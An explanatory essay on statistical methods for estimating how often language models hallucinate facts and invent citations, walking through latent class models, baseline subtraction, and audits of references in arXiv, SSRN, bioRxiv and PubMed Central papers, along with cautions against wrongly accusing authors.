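To use MILC for the writers, a tester would code each source's answer as dead, alive or missing, and add a rule that nobody born before 1900 is still alive. The method would then produce, say, five versions of the true answers, and the tester would grade the language model's claims against each one. It is important to keep those claims out of the latent class model because they may share errors with the sources.

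Suppose the model made 2,000 claims, each about a different writer, and the five versions give hallucination rates of 11.8%, 12.1%, 12.6%, 12.0% and 12.5%. The average is 12.2%. In squared percentage points, W is 0.536 and B is 0.115, so the total variance is 0.536 + 0.115 + 0.023 = 0.674. The 95% margin is 1.6 points, compared with 1.4 if the tester had treated a single version as certain. Neither margin accounts for copying between the sources.

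ONS assumed that values were missing at random, meaning that whether a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself once the other information is taken into account. Death dates break this assumption because living people don't have them. It may be better to code an entry without a death date as "alive" and let the model estimate how often that is wrong.

Birth years are harder because they can take many values. Two sources that err independently will seldom give the same wrong year, so the model counts almost any match as proof that the year is correct. Copied errors therefore do more damage, but they are also easier to detect. If reviewers find a few birth years that are certainly false, and both Wikidata and the web pages give those same years, the two almost certainly have a common origin.

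Oberski and colleagues' approach would suit a tester who has only Wikidata and the library file but can collect several dates for each writer, such as the years of birth, death and first publication. A false link usually makes all three dates wrong, and the model can include a separate group for such cases. Oberski and colleagues recommend at least 500 linked cases. The web search could be a third source, provided the tester excludes pages that reproduce Wikipedia or Wikidata.

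### Which assumption to make

Critics can fairly object that these estimates assume the sources' errors are independent, which nobody can check. Fitting the model with three sources and two error rates for each uses all the information in the data, leaving none to test that assumption.

But trusting one source is also an assumption. Boeschoten and colleagues point out that some researchers have used registers to check surveys about cancer and general health, while others have used surveys to check Swedish registers of rectal cancer and knee operations. In *Using Multiple Imputation of Latent Classes to construct population census table*, Boeschoten adds that relying only on the source believed to be best wastes the information in the others.

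Sometimes every source is wrong in the same direction. Pankowska (2020), in *Measurement error*, describes a Dutch study of how many temporary workers moved to a permanent contract within three months. The share was 5.7% in the survey and 8.5% in the register, but only 3.2% when the researchers allowed for errors in both. A mistake at either date can create a change that never happened, so choosing one source or averaging the two would not have come close to the corrected figure, which itself depends on a model.

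The example with copying shows how the two assumptions are related. The tester sees that Wikidata agrees with the library file on 86% of the writers and with the web search on 86%. The library file and the web search agree with each other on 77%. Every row of this table fits those figures equally well.

| Writers on whom Wikidata and the web are both wrong | Wikidata's error rate | Library's error rate | Web search's error rate |
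|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 36 in 1,000 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 16.3% |
| 80 in 1,000 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| 115 in 1,000 | 14.0% | 0% | 23.0% |

The first row assumes independent errors, and the last treats the library file as the truth. These are the extreme cases, so without further evidence the tester can only say that Wikidata's error rate is between 1% and 14%.

Knowing where each source's information came from narrows the range. If the library's staff took their dates from publishers and civil registers while the web pages were mostly copied from Wikipedia, the lower rows are more plausible, and trusting the library alone is safer than using a latent class model that assumes independence. The model is better when each source's compilers did their own research. Adding a fourth independent source would also help, because four sources give 15 proportions for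 nine unknowns, and the tester can use the remaining six to check for copying or to estimate it.

Reliable evidence about even a few people can show that the sources' errors are not independent. In the example, Wikidata and the web search contradict the library on 115 writers. If errors were independent, the library would be correct for roughly one of them, but with the copying it is correct for 76. A tester who finds death certificates or reliable obituaries for a random 20 of those writers should find the library correct for about 13, which is enough to rule out independence.

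## A worked case: counting invented citations with bibliographic databases

Invented citations are among the easiest hallucinations to check against a database, because the only claim to check is that a publication exists. But the share of references without a matching record can be many times the share that are invented. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the invented share from the unmatched share. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social science) and PubMed Central (biomedical journals). People had submitted these papers, so the result reflects what authors failed to catch as well as what models made up.

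### From raw mismatch to unmatched rate

The program compared only titles, so it left out the 18.2% of references that had none. The *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* gives the matching rules. For each title, the program retrieved the 20 most similar records from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two free bibliographic databases. It accepted a record if the titles were at most three character edits apart, if the differences came to no more than 10% of their combined length, or if the longer title began or ended with the shorter one.

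| Step | Still unmatched |
|---|---|
| Search Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex | 4.9% |
| Remove news articles, reports and other non-academic sources | 2.33% |
| Extract the titles again and repeat the search | 1.54% |
| Search Google Scholar | Lower, and different for each collection |

The language model GPT-4o-mini did the sorting in the second step and the extraction in the third. The third step mostly fixed citations in which a program had mistaken the journal's name for the title. Together, the two steps removed more than two thirds of the raw mismatches. If the model sorted correctly, none of the removed mismatches were invented citations.

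The rules are deliberately lenient. For example, they accept a cited title that begins with a shorter title in the database, to allow for truncated records. But an invented paper whose title starts with "Machine learning for" would also pass if the search returned a record titled just "Machine learning".

### Subtracting the rate from before language models

Some real references still had no match after all this, because the databases have gaps and programs misread reference lists. Zhao and colleagues took the unmatched rate in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, as the normal level of such faults. They counted only the excess over that level as invented, without trying to identify the real references one by one.

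Let h be the share of references that are invented, u the share of real references that fail to match, and c the share of invented ones that match something anyway. Then

Unmatched rate = (1−h)u + h(1−c)

If h was close to zero in 2022 and u was then u₀, subtracting the old rate from the new one gives

Excess = h(1−c−u) + (u−u₀)

When u hasn't changed, the last term disappears, leaving the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen correction, with the false-alarm rate taken from an earlier period instead of an audit. Zhao and colleagues don't divide by 1−c−u, so their estimate is too low whenever some invented references match a database record. If a fifth of invented references matched, an excess of 0.39% would mean that about 0.49% of references were invented.

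The calculation is a regression with a separate constant for each cited journal or conference, so that a shift towards citing poorly indexed journals doesn't look like a rise in invented citations. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Extending the trend to December gave 146,932 invented citations across the four collections in 2025.

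A simpler subtraction works for web links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, took the dead links that models had cited, subtracted those with a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted the rest as invented. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its research mode, 18.5% of links were dead and 5.2% were dead but archived, which left 13.3%. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but their method also counts real pages that were never archived as inventions, which pushes the figures up. They have no baseline to correct for this. Running the same check on links in articles written before 2022 would provide a rough one.

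### Whether ordinary mismatches stayed constant

The subtraction works only if u stayed the same after 2022. The excess is small in three of the four collections, so a slight change in u would matter there.

| Collection | Published excess | Excess if u rose by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 0.29% |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 1.81% |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 0.17% |

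A rise of that size everywhere would cut the August total by about a third, mainly because PubMed Central supplies almost two thirds of it.

There is good evidence against a large change. The unmatched rate was fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022, even though databases and citing habits were changing then. The rate also rose most in the arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed the most signs of AI writing (correlation 0.44), which a general decline in database coverage wouldn't obviously produce.

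Still, u could have drifted for several reasons, one of which is indexing delay. Databases need time to index new work, and a paper from August 2025 cites more work from 2025 than a paper from 2021 does. The Google Scholar step may add to the problem because it accepts a work known only from citations once it has three mentions, which a new, obscure report has had little time to collect. Repeating the analysis using only references with a stated publication year before 2022 would test this explanation. Every database has had years to index those works, so delay is unlikely to explain a rise among them.

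Citing habits are another possible cause. In PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues noticed unmatched references to non-English journals, some with translated titles. They excluded references to any journal or conference that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. This removes many false alarms, but it also removes invented citations that name an invented journal. SSRN had an influx of papers from outside the social sciences, partly through partnerships with journals such as *The Lancet*. The rise in unmatched references remained when the researchers kept only social science papers.

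Document format may also affect the estimate. The program read references from the authors' source files for about 61% of arXiv papers and extracted them from PDFs for the rest. On 2,201 papers available in both forms, three extraction methods produced lists that overlapped by 85% to 94%. Zhao and colleagues call this high agreement, and for most purposes it is. But a disagreement over 6% to 15% of references is large next to an excess of 0.39%, and the comparison doesn't show whether the methods leave equal shares unmatched. Repeating the estimate on source files alone would settle whether format affects it.

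The SSRN estimate calls for particular caution. Dividing the published count of 767 invented citations for August 2025 by the excess of 1.91% gives only about 40,000 usable references that month, while the collection averages nearly 400,000 a month. Either most SSRN references lacked a title or far fewer reference lists were available by then. Either way, the estimate uses only a small part of the collection, and that part may have changed since 2022.

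The researchers also varied their matching rules, accepting titles that differed by up to 15% and works with only two mentions. The rise appeared under every combination. But all the variants are more lenient than the main rules, so they can't show how many invented citations the main rules miss.

### Two checks by hand

Another set of papers lets us check the assumption directly. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from six conferences on language technology. Their program flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. They then searched for the flagged works themselves, stopping on each paper once they had found one invented reference or cleared the paper. They confirmed invented references in 295 papers. Their counts give the following shares.

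| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a flagged reference | 14.3% | 18.1% | +3.8 points |
| Papers with a confirmed invention | 0.3% | 2.6% | +2.3 points |
| Papers with flags but no confirmed invention | 14.0% | 15.5% | +1.4 points |

Subtracting the 2024 rate from the 2025 rate gives a rise of 3.8 points, but the confirmed rise was 2.3. So ordinary mismatches also increased, by more than chance would explain. Reference lists grew by about 3%, which accounts for only part of that increase. Some of the remainder may be invented citations, because Sakai and colleagues gave papers the benefit of the doubt. Their program also had no Google Scholar step, so the drift in Zhao and colleagues' data could well be smaller.

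Zhao and colleagues also checked their estimates without relying on the baseline. Eight students searched the web, without AI tools, for 100 unmatched references per collection from the third quarter of 2025. For all four collections, the estimated share of invented references fell inside the 95% interval for the share the students judged invented.

This is the strongest support for the subtraction, but samples of 100 give imprecise estimates. If 0.65% of a collection's references are unmatched and the students judge 60 of the 100 to be invented, the Wilson interval for that share runs from 50% to 69%. The rate of invented references would then be between 0.33% and 0.45%. The students may also have repeated some of the program's mistakes, since a real paper in an obscure foreign journal is hard for anyone to find online.

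They also did not check any matched references. That would take a lot of work at such low rates, because reviewers would have to check about 3,800 references and find every one genuine to show that no more than 0.1% are invented.

### When the database contains the invention

An invented citation can also pass a database check because the database lists it. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from a 2024 conference. The conference published no such paper, and they found nothing similar by the listed authors, but more than one later paper cites it. Google Scholar creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented citation can get an entry as soon as a published paper includes it.

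Other entries describe real papers inaccurately. Semantic Scholar had cut the title "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural language generation tasks" after the word "natural". Both services had a faulty entry for a well-known OpenAI report, and the mistake has spread to hundreds of later citations. An author who copies such an entry looks careless or dishonest, even if no language model was involved.

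Zhao and colleagues know about the problem, and their three-mention rule is meant to stop an invented citation from counting as evidence that the work exists. The program treats a work as real once three papers have cited it, on the assumption that several papers wouldn't cite the same nonexistent work. That assumption was fair in 2020 but is weaker now, because authors copy from each other's reference lists, and because two authors who ask the same model for sources may get the same invented one.

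The share of references that Google Scholar lists only because other works cite them has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. Many must be genuine but unindexed works, as they were before. But if most of the increase comes from invented references, c is growing and the subtraction misses a larger share of them each year. Suppose that 0.5% of references are invented. The excess would be about 0.45% if a tenth of those found a match, and 0.30% if four tenths did, so the measured rate could fall while the true rate stayed the same.

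Raising the threshold to ten mentions would only postpone the problem and would flag more real works that are obscure. A different kind of evidence would be better, such as a copy of the work, a publisher's table of contents, or a mention from before November 2022. Sakai and colleagues similarly advise authors to take citations from primary sources, such as a conference's own archive.

OpenAlex has different weaknesses. In *OpenAlex* (2025), Borrego and Urbano report that 40% of its 271.3 million records had no abstract in November 2025, and 64% listed no references. Missing abstracts don't affect a search by title, but a tester can't use records without references to find out who else has cited a doubtful work. OpenAlex also discards any reference to a work it hasn't indexed, whereas the commercial databases Web of Science and Scopus keep it as a secondary entry. Discarding these references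 loses real works, but it also keeps invented ones from becoming records the way they do on Google Scholar.

Testers can add another 192 million OpenAlex records with poorer metadata. This should reduce the number of real reports and theses wrongly flagged as invented, but more invented citations may match a record by chance. Anyone comparing years has to use the same set of records for all of them, or the change of database will alter the measured rate of invented citations.

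### Real titles with false authors

Searching by title also misses references that attach a real title to the wrong people. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such cases are relatively minor. Denny, Barbre and colleagues found otherwise in computing education in *Testing Our Foundations* (2027), released in September 2026 ahead of a conference. They took 113,588 references from papers published since 2021, narrowed them to 464 candidates, and looked those up by hand. Thirty were hallucinated by their strict definition, which requires demonstrably false information, not just incomplete information. All thirty appeared in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026.

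Of the thirty invented references, 17 (57%) had a real title but at least some invented authors, so a title search would not have caught them. The true proportion is probably lower, because Denny and colleagues must have missed invented titles attributed to other journals. They compared authors for all 39,620 references that matched a record from the ACM, the computing society whose library they used, but looked for invented titles only among 904 unmatched references that named a computing education venue.

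In the author check, reviewers examined 828 references whose listed authors seemed not to match the ACM's data. In 229 of them, the printed paper was correct and the ACM's copy of the reference list had garbled or dropped a name. Real errors in the author list were about as common, with 225 cases.

The choice of which references to check can change the result even more than the matching rule. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares Zhao and colleagues' work with a 2026 *Lancet* audit of PubMed Central. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, and one paper in 458 was affected in 2025. At the audit's average of 1.4 fabrications per affected paper, the 2025 rate works out to about 0.008% of references, less than a thirtieth of Zhao and colleagues' 0.27%.

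According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, an audit of biomedical papers retrieved the record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the citation. It counted a mismatch as fabricated only if no database contained the cited work. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit could probably catch only those cited with another work's identifier. According to Practical Neurology, the researchers estimated the audit's precision, the share of flagged references that were fabricated, at 91%, but did not estimate its sensitivity, the share of fabricated references that it flagged. The audit is therefore much more useful for listing suspect references than for estimating the rate of fabrication.

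### What one flag is worth

High precision in one setting doesn't carry over to another. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a test in which language models produced 331,809 citations and a program marked 50.3% of them invalid. People checked 400 of the citations marked invalid and confirmed that 392 of them, or 98%, were invalid. They also checked 400 marked valid, and all were real. These figures imply that the program wrongly flags about 2% of real works.

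If the same program checked published papers in which 0.4% of references were invented, it would flag about 2.4% of references, and only 17% of those would be invented. That share might be even lower, since models tend to cite well-known works that are easy to match.

The share of unmatched titles that are hallucinated can differ between models, even when they answer the same requests. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) describes an audit in which Claude Opus 4.8 searched the web for 100 unmatched titles from each of two older models. Opus classed 97 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's titles and 79 of GPT-5.1's as hallucinations, a category that included real works with an inaccurate title. GPT-5.1's other 21 titles were correct, but the program had failed to match them. Counting every unmatched title as a hallucination would have overstated GPT-5.1's rate by about a quarter and Haiku's by 3%.

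Authors and editors can now run such checks with free tools. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references they had checked by hand. Of these references, 33 were invented or had other serious faults, such as a wrong DOI (the standard identifier for publications). The last column shows each tool's error rate applied to a list of 50 sound references.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | False alarms in a list of 50 |
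|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 25 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 24 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 20 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 37 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 14 |

HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than faulty ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the faults, perhaps because it searches only three databases, which mostly cover computing and related fields. The references came from three documents, one of which contained 26 of the 33 faults, so the tools could easily rank differently on other papers. But even HalluCiteChecker would flag 14 references in a list of 50 sound ones. An author can check those in about an hour, but an editor who rejected papers because of these flags would reject nearly all of them.

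### A rate for a population and a charge against an author

Researchers can estimate the rate of invented references without knowing which ones are invented. Zhao and colleagues use "hallucinated citations" for the excess as a whole, not for particular references. They calculate the probability that an unmatched reference is invented by dividing the excess by the sum of the excess and the baseline rate. With an excess of 0.39% and a baseline of, say, 0.26%, the probability is 60%. That is good enough for estimating a total, because the calculation allows for the other 40%, but two in five accusations based on unmatched references would be wrong.

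Several flagged references in one paper are much stronger evidence of invention than one. Sakai and colleagues confirmed an invented reference in 5% of the papers with one flag, 41% of those with three, 61% of those with four, and all ten with nine or more. But two thirds of the papers with a confirmed invention had only one or two flags, so a rule that ignored such papers would miss most cases.

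The consequences for authors can be serious. Denny and colleagues report that arXiv has proposed long bans for people who submit fabricated references, and that some computing education venues reject such papers without review. Before anyone makes a charge, they should at least:

1. Read the reference in the paper itself, because the database's copy may be faulty. Borrego and Urbano cite a study of three journals from one publisher in which at least 9% of the references registered with Crossref, a major source for OpenAlex, did not appear in the articles.
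2. Search by authors, identifier and original-language title as well as by the printed title.
3. Look for positive evidence that the reference is false, such as proceedings in which no paper starts on the stated page.
4. Have a second person repeat the search independently.
5. Find out whether a database or an earlier paper already contained the false entry, and ask the author where it came from.

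The first four steps can establish that a work doesn't exist. Only the fifth helps determine who invented it, and the answer will often remain uncertain. Sakai and colleagues therefore argue against automatic penalties and prefer that authors correct their reference lists before publication. An author who copied a false entry from Google Scholar didn't fabricate the citation, but still failed to read the work they cited, as people did long before language models.
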